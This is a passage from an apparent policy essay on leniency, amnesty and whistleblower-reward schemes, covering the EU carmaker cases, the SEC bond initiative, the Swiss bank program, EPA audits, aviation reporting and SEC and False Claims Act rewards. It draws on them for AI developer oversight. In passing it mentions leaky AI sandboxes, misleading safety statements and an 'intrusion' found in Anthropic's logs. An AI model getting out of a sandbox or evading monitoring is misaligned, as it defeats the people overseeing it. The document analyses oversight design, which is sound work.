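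Leniency worked in this case insofar as the Commission learned of an agreement about pollution and got evidence from the inside. But the public did not hear about the meetings until *Der Spiegel* reported them in July 2017, about 19 months after Daimler's confession. The Commission inspected the companies that October and announced the fines almost four years later.

The Commission later punished carmakers in a second case, over the recycling agreement. One aim of that agreement, according to the Commission statement that Paulic quotes, was to reduce the pressure on companies "to go beyond legal requirements". In both cases the companies broke the law by coordinating. The Commission did not decide whether the diesel cars met emission standards, and if each carmaker had chosen a small tank by itself, Daimler would have had no cartel to confess.

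Companies can cooperate on safety without forming a cartel. In *Case AT.40178* (2021), the European Commission sent the carmakers a letter listing eight kinds of joint work on the same technology that it saw no reason to act against, including a standard filler neck and shared minimum quality requirements for parts. It accepted the minimum requirements partly because each company remained free to set stricter ones. By the same reasoning, AI developers could probably agree on a minimum standard for sealing a sandbox. An agreement not to exceed that standard could be illegal, and the first developer to report such an agreement could ask for leniency.

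## Amnesties for violations that are common but not coordinated

Cartel leniency doesn't help a firm that broke a rule by itself, because the firm has no partners to report. An authority can still let the firm report its own violation and pay a known sum instead of risking a larger one.

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, analyzed how an authority should design this bargain. A firm that keeps quiet expects to pay pF, the chance of being caught multiplied by the fine. If a self-reporting firm pays r, it should report whenever

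r < pF

If the authority sets r just below pF, breaking the rule costs almost as much as before, so deterrence barely changes. The authority saves money because it doesn't have to search for violators that come forward.

Suppose 1,000 of 2,000 firms break a rule. Inspectors check one firm in ten, and each inspection costs $50,000. The fine is $1 million, so a violator expects to pay $100,000. The authority then offers to settle for $99,000 with any firm that reports itself, and all the violators accept.

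| | Inspections only | Self-reporting at $99,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms inspected | 200 of 2,000 | 100 of the 1,000 silent firms |
| Cost of inspections | $10 million | $5 million |
| Violations the authority learns about | 100 | 1,000 |
| Penalties collected | $100 million | $99 million |

The authority learns about ten times as many violations for half the inspection cost. But it has to keep inspecting firms that don't report, or nobody will have a reason to pay $99,000. *Creating incentives for industry self-policing* (2000), an evaluation of a US environmental program, concluded for this reason that self-policing reduces inspection costs without eliminating them. Kaplow and Shavell pointed out a second benefit, which is that a self-reporter pays a known sum and no longer risks a much larger one.

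The example leaves out D, the harm to a firm from disclosure that no discount removes. With D included, a firm reports only if r + D is less than pF, so a complete waiver isn't enough when D alone exceeds pF. Cartel members in that position may still confess for fear that a partner will, but firms that broke a rule separately usually lack that pressure. To get them to report, an authority needs frequent inspections, heavy fines, or some way for one firm's report to expose another.

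Kaplow and Shavell's scheme is permanent, but an amnesty window covers violations that firms have already committed, so the authority can charge much less than the expected fine, pF, during the window without encouraging those violations. If firms expect another window in a few years, though, they may count on the discount when they decide whether to break the rule.

### Municipal bonds: two witnesses to one false statement

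US cities, school districts and other public bodies borrow by issuing bonds. They usually sell the bonds to an underwriter, which is a bank or broker that resells them to investors. Under a federal rule, most issuers must promise to publish financial information until they repay the bonds. When they sell new bonds, the offering document must disclose any serious failure to keep such promises in the previous five years. Many issuers missed filings and then wrote in their next offering document that they had made all of them.

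Issuers didn't need to conspire to miss these filings. Brumley (2022), in *What Is the Interplay Between Auditing and Regulatory Investigations?*, notes that the rule had no enforcement mechanism, so issuers came to see the filings as practically optional. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, could punish a false statement in an offering document but had little power over a missed filing.

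In March 2014 the SEC opened an amnesty window, the Municipalities Continuing Disclosure Cooperation (MCDC) initiative. Underwriters had until September 10 to report false statements from the previous five years, and issuers eventually had until December 1. An underwriter paid $20,000 to $60,000 per offering, capped at $100,000 to $500,000 depending on the underwriter's size, according to JD Supra's *SEC Announces First Wave of MCDC Underwriter Sanctions*. It also had to hire a consultant to review its procedures. Issuers paid no fine, but they had to catch up on missed filings, set up procedures and training, and disclose the settlement in their offering documents for five years.

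The issuer and the underwriter were both responsible for the same false statement, and either could report it alone. The head of the SEC's municipal enforcement unit called this a "modified prisoner's dilemma" at a conference (Higgins, 2014). A self-reporter had to identify everyone involved in the transaction, and the law firm Bracewell expected the SEC to check those names against its list of self-reporters. Anyone who missed the deadline could face a fine, a more serious fraud charge and a demand to admit liability.

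The cap made underwriters especially dangerous to issuers. A large underwriter paid $60,000 for each offering it reported, up to a limit of $500,000, which it reached with the ninth offering. It could then report any number of further offerings at no extra cost, and each report exposed another issuer.

Underwriters took part in large numbers. The SEC (2016) charged 72 of them, which together had about 96% of the market. They paid $18 million, an average of $250,000 each, according to The Bond Buyer's *MCDC's Appropriateness, Effect on Market Disclosure Debated*. Most issuers did not take part, even though anyone could look up their missed filings. *Regulatory Amnesty*, an early draft of a study of the initiative, estimated that only 2% of non-compliant issuers did.

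An underwriter had many potential accusers. If it had worked with 100 non-compliant issuers and each independently had a 2% chance of reporting, the chance that at least one would report was 87%. An issuer might have dealt with only one or two underwriters, but it also had a good chance of being named because most of the market took part.

The issuers therefore probably stayed silent more because the penalty was small than because exposure was unlikely. As Brumley notes, the SEC rarely fines municipalities, because taxpayers would have to pay. If an issuer had to spend $50,000 on lawyers to review its old filings and self-report, but being caught later would cost it $40,000, it would save money by keeping quiet, even if it were certain that its underwriter had already named it. An authority can arrange for firms to expose one another and still get few confessions if exposure costs them little.

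By February 2016 the SEC was contacting issuers that had not reported themselves but whose underwriters had reported them, according to the law firm Chapman and Cutler (2016). That August the SEC (2016) charged 71 issuers and other borrowers, including hospitals and colleges, and its enforcement director credited the initiative with "increased compliance".

*The Impact of Regulatory Leniency on Compliance* (Maffett, Samuels and Zhou, 2025) found that, after the initiative, offering documents were less likely to contain false claims about past filings, particularly if the underwriter had taken part. But issuers' compliance with the duty to file fell by 9% compared with a control group of issuers that disclosed voluntarily. Maffett and colleagues suggest that the initiative may have made compliance worse by exposing how weak the existing rules were. An issuer could stay out of trouble by truthfully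 admitting that it hadn't filed. Similarly, an amnesty for AI developers that had made misleading safety statements might lead to more accurate statements without making the tests any safer.

Brumley reached the opposite conclusion about filings, finding that issuers with poor records filed about 32% more disclosures after the initiative, relative to issuers with good records. Some of these may have been overdue reports, since JD Supra also noted a rush to catch up. Issuers with unusually poor records might also have improved somewhat without the initiative. Both studies could be right if negligent issuers improved while more diligent ones became less careful. Maffett and colleagues' comparison with issuers that disclosed voluntarily is probably the better test of overall compliance, because both of Brumley's groups were subject to the initiative.

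Lawyers had other complaints. Addleman (2015), in *Surge of Settlements Under the SEC's MCDC Initiative Casts Doubt*, questioned how lenient the terms were, since the first 36 underwriters had to settle charges of willfully breaking securities law and paid $9.29 million. Higgins thought underwriters and issuers had a strong incentive to over-report, because silence risked much harsher penalties and the SEC might take no action over minor violations they reported. The initiative also didn't protect individuals, so a finance director who advised a city to come forward could risk a case against herself.

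### Swiss banks: following the money

In 2008 the Swiss bank UBS announced that it was under criminal investigation for helping Americans evade tax and would stop serving certain US clients. Smaller Swiss banks competed for those clients' money. One of them, Hyposwiss, opened at least 275 accounts for US clients after August 2008. Its general counsel wrote that month, "Why should we freely throw away a good business opportunity?" The banks had separately adopted the same illegal practice, and some took over clients directly from one another.

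In August 2013, the US Department of Justice announced an amnesty for Swiss banks, excluding the 14 it was already investigating. Any other Swiss bank with reason to believe it had committed tax offenses could avoid prosecution if it applied by the end of the year, gave a full account of its US business and paid a penalty.

Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement* with Switzerland, the penalty was 20% of the highest combined value of undeclared accounts that existed on August 1, 2008. The rate was 30% for accounts opened between then and the end of February 2009, and 50% for later ones. A bank with $100 million, $20 million and $10 million in the three groups would owe $20 million, $6 million and $5 million, or $31 million in total. Banks therefore paid a higher rate for clients they took after the UBS case had become public. A bank could also predict its penalty fairly well,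 at least if it knew which accounts counted.

A bank could reduce its penalty by persuading clients to declare their accounts to the US tax authority, the IRS, before the bank signed its agreement. Clients could also reduce their own penalties by declaring early. Most who came forward voluntarily paid 27.5% of the account's highest value, but from August 2014 the rate was 50% if the government had already publicly identified their bank. For a client with $1 million, waiting could add $225,000 to the penalty.

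The program also made each bank a source of evidence about others. For every US account closed since August 2008, a bank had to provide monthly information on transfers and identify the institutions that had sent or received the money. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States and Switzerland Issue Joint Statement Regarding Tax Evasion Investigations* called this a key component because it would let investigators "follow the money" to other banks. A bank that had accepted a client from a rival therefore had to worry about the rival's records, even if the two had never agreed to break the law. In the earlier notation, the transfers raised q above p.

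Many Swiss banks applied. The department received 106 letters of intent (U.S. Department of Justice's *June 2014 Update on the Tax Division’s Program for Non-Prosecution Agreements* (2014)), and Financial Advisor's *Swiss Banks Seek Tax Amnesty as One-Third Accept U.S. Offer* put participation at about a third of Swiss banks. By January 2016, 80 banks had signed agreements and paid more than $1.36 billion, an average of about $17 million each. Some of the banks that sent letters but did not sign agreements may have applied as a precaution.

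Most banks paid far less than the headline rates suggest. i360Gov's *U.S. slaps $1.3B in penalties on Swiss banks*, citing USA Today, reports that the settlements covered more than 34,000 accounts holding as much as $48 billion, so the penalties came to about 3% of that amount. Presumably, clients had already declared many of those accounts or declared them in time. Hyposwiss, by then renamed HSZH, paid $49.8 million on accounts that had held up to $1.12 billion. Banks that stayed out of the program, or were shut out, could face large penalties. Accounting Today's *Last Swiss Bank Settles in $1.37 Billion Tax Evasion Program* reports that Julius Baer, a larger bank outside the program, expected to pay about $547 million.

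Much of the difference between the banks and the bond issuers is probably due to the threats they faced. UBS had already made a deal with prosecutors, another Swiss bank had pleaded guilty, and a criminal case could put a bank out of business. A school district that had missed a filing faced no comparable threat.

Banks that thought they were innocent could also use the program to request a letter stating that they were not a target, but first they had to pay an independent examiner to investigate them and list the witnesses and files examined. They could not apply until July 2014, six months after the deadline for admitting guilt. If the examiner found offenses, the department would consider letting the bank switch to the group admitting guilt only in extraordinary circumstances. A bank that was unsure about its past therefore had good reason to check before the first deadline. Only four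 banks and one cooperative qualified for a letter on these terms, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Reaches Final Resolutions Under Swiss Bank Program*.

The Swiss Bankers Association criticized the cost and complained that it was unclear who counted as a US client. As in the bond initiative, individuals got no protection, and banks had to name the people who had run the business. The evidence that the program worked comes mostly from the US government. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Final Swiss Bank Program Category 2 Resolution*, an IRS official said that more than 54,000 taxpayers had come forward and paid more than $8 billion, but did not estimate how many had done so because of the program. That number is hard to estimate without a comparison group, though clients whose banks were about to hand over records had a strong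 reason to confess.

### Environmental violations: who reports, and do they improve?

The bond and bank programs were mainly ways to settle old violations. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a standing offer that is also meant to make firms look for new ones. Stafford's *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?* explains that under the EPA's 1995 audit policy, the agency eliminates or reduces civil penalties for violations that a facility finds through a documented self-audit, discloses and corrects within 60 days. The EPA can still recover the money a firm saved by breaking the rule, such as the price of a filter it didn't buy.

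Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found in *Coerced Confessions* (2008) that facilities were more likely to report themselves under the policy if regulators had recently inspected them or taken other enforcement action against them. Kaplow and Shavell's condition predicts this, since a recent inspection raises a firm's estimate of p.

*Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* did not find that inspections encourage self-reports. It compared 551 companies that used the policy between 1998 and 2000 with 551 that had not used it and that regulators had caught breaking environmental law. But regulators catch many violators by inspecting them, so the comparison group had probably been inspected more than a typical company, which would hide any such effect.

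The same study found that large companies used the policy more than small ones, and that companies mostly used it for paperwork violations, such as unfiled reports, rather than more serious emissions or permit violations. In a 2004 study, Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico also found that self-reported violations tended to be minor, and suggested that the policy was a bad deal for firms with serious ones. A missing form costs little to correct and isn't embarrassing, but a firm that admits to a toxic leak may face lawsuits and an expensive repair. The EPA's discount does not cover those costs, so D can exceed pF for the violations that matter most.

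Firms that report their own violations seem to improve. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that firms that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later had better compliance and environmental performance. An earlier version of the study also found fewer accidents that released toxic pollution, with strong evidence of this at facilities with clean compliance records but none at those with worse histories. Regulators meanwhile reduced their scrutiny of self-policing facilities, and if they did so even for those with bad records, they were trusting some firms that had not earned it.

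Firms that volunteer may already have decided to clean up, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement the policy caused. In *Virtue or Else*, published in Stanford Social Innovation Review, Short stresses that promises of self-regulation work only under certain conditions. Her research with Toffel suggests that firms follow through more when regulators watch them closely, and less when they made the promise under an explicit threat. An amnesty that uses threats to bring firms in may therefore make them less likely to keep their promises.

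### Aviation: reports from the people involved

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its way to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly avoided the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

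The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, responded by inviting pilots and others to report hazards. Many didn't trust an agency that could suspend their licenses. In 1976 NASA, which can't punish them, took over collecting the reports through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA removes names and other identifying details before adding a report to a public database, and the FAA may not use the reports for enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes.

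Pilots get partial immunity in return for reporting. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still put the violation on the pilot's record, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot reported within ten days, had no FAA violation in the previous five years, and broke the rule inadvertently rather than deliberately. The violation must also not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.

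ASRS receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. NASA's analysts alert the FAA and others to urgent hazards, and researchers search the database for recurring problems. The number of reports does not measure how common a hazard is, because people choose what to report and may file more reports after reading about a problem. It is also hard to separate the system's effect on accidents from the effects of better aircraft, instruments and training.

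A second system, the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), collects reports inside airlines. A committee with members from the airline, the FAA and usually the employees' union reviews each report and tries to agree on a remedy, such as retraining. The program excludes crimes, drug and alcohol use, and deliberate falsification. Unlike NASA, the committee can find out who was involved and fix a problem at that airline, but employees have to trust their managers. American Airlines' program for pilots lapsed in 2008 after the company and the union failed to agree on its terms. The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2009 that the FAA was not getting the program's full benefits, partly because it made little use of the reports to spot national trends.

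Both systems mainly protect individuals who made honest mistakes. They offer an airline little relief for cutting corners as a matter of policy, so they are a better model for spreading a warning without assigning blame than for getting a company to confess. In the case of the misconfigured sandboxes, if someone had anonymously reported that a contractor had left an internet connection open, the contractor's other clients would have known what to check.

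### Why firms may prefer not to look

Self-reporting schemes can discourage firms from investigating themselves, because a firm that finds a violation has to report it or risk a harsher punishment for hiding it. Jennifer Arlen, a law professor, described a version of this problem in 1994. Monitoring employees deters some crimes but also makes the government more likely to learn about the rest, so a company that is liable for every crime it uncovers may prefer to monitor less.

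For example, a firm might think there is a 50% chance it has a fault. An audit would cost 3, the fine is 100, and outsiders would discover the fault 10% of the time. The authority offers self-reporters a penalty of 9.9, just below pF. For simplicity, D is zero.

| What the firm does | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Doesn't look | 5 |
| Looks, and reports any fault | 7.95 |
| Looks, and hides any fault | 8 or more |

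Once the firm has found a fault, it should report it, as Kaplow and Shavell's condition implies. But it does best not to look. If c is the cost of the audit and h is the chance of finding a fault, the firm looks only if

r < pF − c/h

In this example r would have to be below 4. A permanent discount that large would reduce the expected penalty for a known violation by more than half and so weaken deterrence. Rare faults are harder still. If the chance of a fault is 5%, c/h is 60, and even a complete waiver would not make the audit worthwhile. (A firm may also want to find a fault so that it can fix it before it does damage, which the example leaves out.)

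Pfaff and Sanchirico proposed in 2000 that fines should depend on how hard a firm had looked for violations. If the authority in the example doubled the fine to 200 for any firm that had not audited itself, not looking would have an expected cost of 10, and the firm would do better to audit itself and report what it finds. If the chance of a fault were 5%, the fine would have to be about 700 to have the same effect.

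Regulators usually can't observe directly how hard a firm looked for violations, so Pfaff and Sanchirico suggested relying on evidence such as whether the firm disclosed the violation, whether it tried to correct it, and how the regulator found out. Regulators can also make relief depend on regular audits. The EPA waives the entire punitive part of a fine only if the firm found the violation through a systematic audit or compliance program, and otherwise cuts it by 75%.

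A firm can satisfy such a condition with a shallow audit, and even an honest audit can miss things. Anthropic's first search of its logs, for example, missed the transcripts that contained its fourth intrusion. Using an outside auditor makes it harder for a firm to keep the search deliberately shallow.

Louisiana provides some evidence that outside audits help. On the day the SEC announced the bond initiative, state legislators introduced a bill requiring each issuer's annual auditor to test whether the issuer had made its required filings. The law took effect that August. Brumley found that Louisiana issuers with poor records increased their filings by a further 59% compared with similar issuers elsewhere. Their borrowing costs on new bonds also fell by 0.11 percentage points, a saving of $110,000 a year on $100 million of debt, while the federal initiative alone had no effect on borrowing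 costs. This is one study of one state, and the auditors had an easy job because the filings had to be posted on a public website. An auditor would find it much harder to check whether an AI developer had sealed its sandboxes or kept its graders away from its models' reasoning.

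## Paying whistleblowers: how the schemes work and what they achieve

The engineer who set up a leaky sandbox may already know about the leak, which an auditor would have to discover. Amnesties for firms offer that engineer nothing, and leniency at most keeps a company's staff out of prison. A whistleblower reward gives an individual a reason to speak even if the employer wants silence.

The largest reward schemes are in the United States and follow two models. In one, the whistleblower gives information to a regulator, which decides whether to bring a case. In the other, the whistleblower sues the company on the government's behalf.

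### A tip to the SEC

Suppose an accountant at a publicly traded company learns that its managers are inventing sales. The accountant can report them to the SEC, the securities regulator that ran the bond amnesty, under a program that Congress created in 2010. If the accountant fears losing their job, they can file anonymously through a lawyer, who confirms their identity and keeps it from the SEC until an award is due.

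If the SEC wins a case with more than $1 million in sanctions, the accountant can apply for an award. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) sets out the main conditions. The information must be original and have led to the successful case, and the accountant must have volunteered it before investigators asked. The award is 10% to 30% of the money the SEC collects, so if it collects $20 million, the accountant would receive $2 million to $6 million. If 30% would come to $5 million or less, the SEC normally awards the full 30%, unless the whistleblower took part in the violation, delayed reporting it or interfered with the company's own reporting system.

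A whistleblower can give the SEC useful help and still receive no award. In one case from 2025, a whistleblower explained complicated transactions to SEC staff, identified key witnesses and helped with subpoenas. The SEC paid nothing because it had collected no money by the time it decided the claim.

Very few tips lead to an award. The table combines figures from the SEC, Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?* and Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Whistleblower Program Sees Dramatic Drop in 2025 Award Payouts*. One column excludes tips from two people who send the SEC thousands a year.

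| Fiscal year | All tips | Tips without the two prolific filers | People awarded | Total awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about 18,000 | about 11,000 | 68 | $600 million |
| 2024 | about 25,000 | about 11,000 | 47 | $255 million |
| 2025 | about 27,000 | about 15,000 | 48 | $60 million |

Awards usually relate to tips from several years earlier, so these figures give only a rough success rate. Excluding the two prolific filers, the SEC made about six awards per 1,000 tips in 2023 and three in 2025. People who reach the stage of claiming an award are more likely to succeed. In 2025 the SEC granted awards to 48 people and refused 275, a success rate of about 15%.

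*SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026) counts 65 awards worth more than $158 million in the year to September 2026. Annual totals vary widely because a few huge awards dominate them, such as the $279 million award that made up almost half of the 2023 total. They also depend on how much the SEC collects from offenders. The SEC (2026) obtained orders for $1.095 billion in fiscal 2026, and even 30% of that would be $329 million, little more than half of what it awarded in 2023.

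Critics worry that rewards attract false and trivial tips. The two prolific filers sent about 12,000 tips in 2025, which gives this worry some support. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) cites complaints that the SEC has only 30 to 50 people to sift through tips. With a staff of 40, each person would have had 675 tips to read in 2025.

Beri and Baker reply that false tips do little harm to compliance unless they succeed. Suppose the fine is 100, and a firm that breaks the rule has a 30% chance of paying it. If false tips give an innocent firm a 1% chance of paying, obeying the rule still saves a firm 29 on average. If they give it a 15% chance, obeying saves only 15, and the rule deters about half as much. An office that reliably rejects bad tips therefore keeps most of the deterrent effect, but sifting through them still takes time and delays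 work on good tips.

Another objection is that a whistleblower may let a violation continue so that the fine grows. Suppose a fraud would bring sanctions of $20 million if it ended now and $30 million if it ran for another year. A whistleblower who expects an award of 20% of the sanctions would get $4 million by reporting now or $6 million by reporting next year. Even with a 30% chance that a colleague reports first and takes the whole award, waiting is worth $4.2 million on average, slightly more than reporting now. But if the SEC would cut the share to 15% because of the delay, waiting is worth only $3.15 million.

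The SEC reduced eight awards for unreasonable delay in 2025. It can punish only the delays it can prove, and it rarely knows exactly when someone first understood what they were seeing. In Beri and Baker's 30 cases, at least 67% of whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. This is limited evidence that rewards don't encourage delay, because only four of the 30 used a procedure that could have paid them, and the others had nothing to gain by waiting.

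Whistleblowers also wait a long time for their money. The SEC paid about $170 million in 2025 but granted only about $60 million in new awards, so most of the payments were for awards from earlier years.

### Suing on the government's behalf

The False Claims Act punishes anyone who knowingly cheats the US government out of money, for example by billing Medicare for treatment that nobody received. A private person can bring the case, known as a qui tam suit, and keep part of the money it recovers.

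The whistleblower files the suit in secret and gives the evidence to the Justice Department. The department has 60 days to investigate and decide whether to join, but it usually asks the court for more time and often takes years. The whistleblower receives 15% to 25% of the recovery if the department joins, and 25% to 30% if the whistleblower wins alone.

Under the act, defendants can owe three times the government's losses, plus penalties. A hospital chain that overbilled Medicare by $10 million could owe $30 million before penalties. The whistleblower would get $4.5 million to $7.5 million of that with the department's help, or $7.5 million to $9 million without it. Only the first person to file can pursue a given fraud, so colleagues who know about it have the same reason to hurry as members of a cartel under a first-in rule.

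By September 2025, whistleblowers had filed 18,253 of these suits since Congress strengthened the act in 1986, according to the Justice Department's *Fraud Statistics*. The suits produced about $61 billion in settlements and judgments, 71% of everything recovered under the act, and whistleblowers received nearly $10 billion. The department has said it joins fewer than a quarter of suits, but those it joined account for 87% of the $61 billion. Companies settle more readily when the government joins a suit, and the department presumably also picks the stronger cases. Whistleblowers who file weak suits usually receive nothing.

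The Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* announced record recoveries and a record 1,297 whistleblower suits, up from 980 the year before. The number of suits is a better sign of how the program is doing than the amount recovered, because about $1.8 billion came from two judgments that are under appeal, as Ropes & Gray's *False Claims Act Insights* (2026) reports. Without them the total would be about $5 billion, less than in 2014 or 2021. The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance*, from a group that supports whistleblowers, adds that the government has not yet collected on some large judgments, which helps explain why whistleblowers' awards that year came to only 6% of recoveries in their suits.

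The act covers only fraud against the government, and health care made up 84% of the 2025 total. But it can cover false promises about security. Ropes & Gray counted nine cybersecurity settlements worth more than $52 million in 2025. In one, a company paid $9.8 million for selling gene-sequencing systems with security flaws. The department had argued that the company's assurances were false whether or not anyone had broken in. An employee could have reported this violation as soon as the company made the assurances, whereas most penalties for unsafe conduct come after an accident.

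The private suits may not survive in their present form. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida ruled them unconstitutional because a whistleblower who sues for the government acts as a federal officer without a proper appointment. An appeals court threw out that ruling on September 1, 2026, holding that whistleblowers are not officers because their role ends with the case (Morgan Lewis, *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions*, 2026). It told the lower court to consider whether the suits give private people too much of the president's power to enforce the law. Three Supreme Court justices have invited challenges to the suits. The SEC's program avoids this problem because the agency itself decides whether to bring each case.

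### Newer schemes in the US and Britain

In July 2025, the US Antitrust Division added a reward program to its leniency policy. The program offers whistleblowers up to 30% of criminal fines and other recoveries of at least $1 million, according to Weil's *A Million Reasons to Report*. The US Postal Service pays the awards, so the crime must have some connection with the mail.

The first award, of $1 million, came on January 29, 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Antitrust Division Awards First $1 Million Whistleblower Payout*). EBLOCK, an online auction platform for used cars, had bought another auction company in 2020 and learned that it was involved in rigging bids. EBLOCK agreed to pay a $3.28 million fine, and the whistleblower received about 30% of it. Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that the case met the postal requirement because someone had mailed documents about the scheme. Even a very harmful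 price-fixing scheme might not qualify if it were run entirely by email.

An award within seven months looks fast compared with the SEC's record, though the investigation may have been well advanced when the program began. Morgan Lewis' *DOJ Pays First Whistleblower Award Under Antitrust Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026) quotes Omeed Assefi, a senior official in the division, describing a "frenzy" of new reports. Assefi was promoting the program, and many of the reports could be poor. Still, a company considering whether to seek leniency doesn't know which reports are good, so even poor ones may push it to confess sooner.

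British authorities doubted for longer that rewards work. In 2014 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority told Parliament they had seen no empirical evidence that rewards led to more or better disclosures. Policy has since shifted. In 2023 the Competition and Markets Authority raised its maximum reward for cartel informants from £100,000 to £250,000. In November 2025 HM Revenue and Customs, the tax authority, began offering 15% to 30% of the tax it collects because of a tip, if the tip brings in at least £1.5 million.

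The two British schemes would pay very different amounts for a large case. The CMA's maximum reward would have been 0.3% of the carmakers' £77.7 million recycling settlement, while the US SEC's minimum rate of 10% would have given an informant about £7.8 million. A cap keeps the scheme cheap and gives informants little to gain by waiting, but it may not compensate a well-paid executive for risking their career. According to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments*, a 2024 report by the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, found that monetary awards encourage people to come forward.

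### Do rewards bring more wrongdoing to light?

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) traced who first exposed 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care, where the False Claims Act often lets them claim a share of the money recovered, and 14% in other industries.

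That gap is the best-known evidence for rewards, but the two groups differ in more than the money on offer. Health care fraud often produces bills that a nurse or clerk can copy, while an accounting fraud may be visible only to a few executives. The sample also includes only exposed frauds, so if rewards brought out many that would otherwise have stayed hidden, the true benefit would be larger than a comparison of shares suggests.

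Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos (2021) came closer to isolating the effect of money in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*. US appeals courts have interpreted the False Claims Act differently, which made suits more rewarding for whistleblowers in some parts of the country than in others. Stronger incentives led to more suits, longer Justice Department investigations and a larger share of suits ending in settlements.

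If most of the extra suits had been meritless, the department should have dropped them quickly and fewer should have settled, so this is good evidence against the objection about trivial claims. It is not conclusive, because a ruling that favors whistleblowers may also make weak suits harder to dismiss, and companies might then settle just to end them.

Finding more fraud is useful only if firms then behave better. *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing* (Jaron Wilde, 2017) compared companies whose employees had made whistleblowing complaints to the US government with similar companies. After the complaints, the companies were less likely to misreport their finances and avoided tax less aggressively for at least two years. The employees were mostly complaining of retaliation and had no prospect of a reward, so the study supports whistleblowing in general more than paying for it.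 Some of these companies may also have been at their worst when the employee complained and would have improved anyway.

Jetson Leder-Luis's *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* used Medicare payment records to estimate the value of deterrence. It compared spending on several kinds of treatment that whistleblower suits had targeted with spending on treatments they had not. Suits that brought in about $1.9 billion in settlements saved Medicare roughly $19 billion over five years, because providers billed less for the targeted treatments. At the average award rate since 1986, whistleblowers would have received about $310 million of the settlements, less than 2% of the savings.

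Those cases were unusually large and had a clear effect on billing, so the average suit is unlikely to save ten times its settlement. Some of the drop in spending may also have come from doctors giving up legitimate treatment for fear of being sued. But even if the estimate were five times too high, the savings would far exceed the rewards. Measuring a similar benefit would be much harder in AI safety, where no payment records show how many dangerous tests a developer decided not to run.

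### Why people report, and what it costs them

Beri and Baker studied what motivates whistleblowers and what deters them. They drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, covering 1978 to 2020 and 15 industries, and spent 90 to 180 minutes researching each one. At least 87% of the whistleblowers appeared to have some moral motive, 33% a grudge, and 27% a financial motive, and many had more than one. Money may have been the only motive in one case, that of Harry Markopolos, an outsider who reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud.

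The 87% and the 27% do not show that morality motivates whistleblowers more than money does. Only four of the 30 used a procedure that could have rewarded them, so most had little chance to act for money. More importantly, everyone in the sample spoke up. The study can describe people who reported without being paid, but a reward scheme is meant to reach people who stayed silent, and they may have different motives. Beri and Baker acknowledge this problem and tried to reduce it by noting what they could about colleagues who knew and said nothing, but this information was too patchy to publish.

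The sample is also skewed towards famous cases. Only 13% of the whistleblowers sought anonymity, probably because anonymous informants rarely become well known. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, including 20% to 30% who were wrongly dismissed (the ranges reflect cases with missing information). Retaliation can itself make a case famous, since a dismissed employee may sue or speak publicly, so the rate for ordinary whistleblowers may be lower. But retaliation was also common in the corporate frauds. Of the employees Dyck and colleagues could identify by name, 82% said that they had lost their job, left under pressure or had their duties significantly changed.

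A rough calculation shows how money and conscience might combine. Suppose an engineer faces a 60% chance of retaliation that would cost $2 million in lost earnings, for an expected loss of $1.2 million. A 5% chance of a $10 million reward is worth $500,000, which reduces the expected loss to $700,000. The engineer reports only if doing the right thing is worth at least that much to them, compared with $1.2 million without the reward. On these figures, the reward mostly adds reports from people who already wanted to speak but were deterred by the expected loss.

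This assumes that the reward leaves the moral motive intact. If being paid made reporting feel less honorable, and so lowered its moral value to the engineer by $600,000, the reward would make a report less likely. Economists call this crowding out. The danger is greatest when the reward is small or improbable, because the expected payment then does little to offset the loss.

Experiments on rewarding whistleblowers have had mixed results. In *Motivating Whistleblowers* (2020), Jeffrey Butler, Danila Serra and Giancarlo Spagnolo had participants play employees who could report a manager for breaking the law at the public's expense. They varied whether reporting earned a reward and whether other people could express approval or disapproval. Rewards made reporting considerably more common and did not substantially weaken the effect of wanting others' approval.

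Other studies found crowding out where the calculation suggests it would occur. In *The Incentives Matrix* (2010), Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel asked employees how they would respond to various kinds of misconduct. When people found the misconduct morally offensive, a reward could be unnecessary or even counterproductive. In *Hijacking the Moral Imperative* (2017), Leslie Berger, Stephen Perreault and James Wainberg found that a reward program could discourage people from reporting a fraud too small to qualify for payment. Thresholds such as the SEC's $1 million carry this risk, because employees can infer from them that smaller violations don't matter.

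Beri and Baker cite a 2023 review by Wallmeier, which found that rewards generally increase reporting in experiments, but that the evidence conflicts on whether they crowd out moral motives. Laboratory participants don't risk their careers or friendships, and survey respondents only imagine doing so. If reporting is much riskier in real life, fewer people will report from conscience alone, and a large reward should matter more than it does in the laboratory.

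### Going around the company

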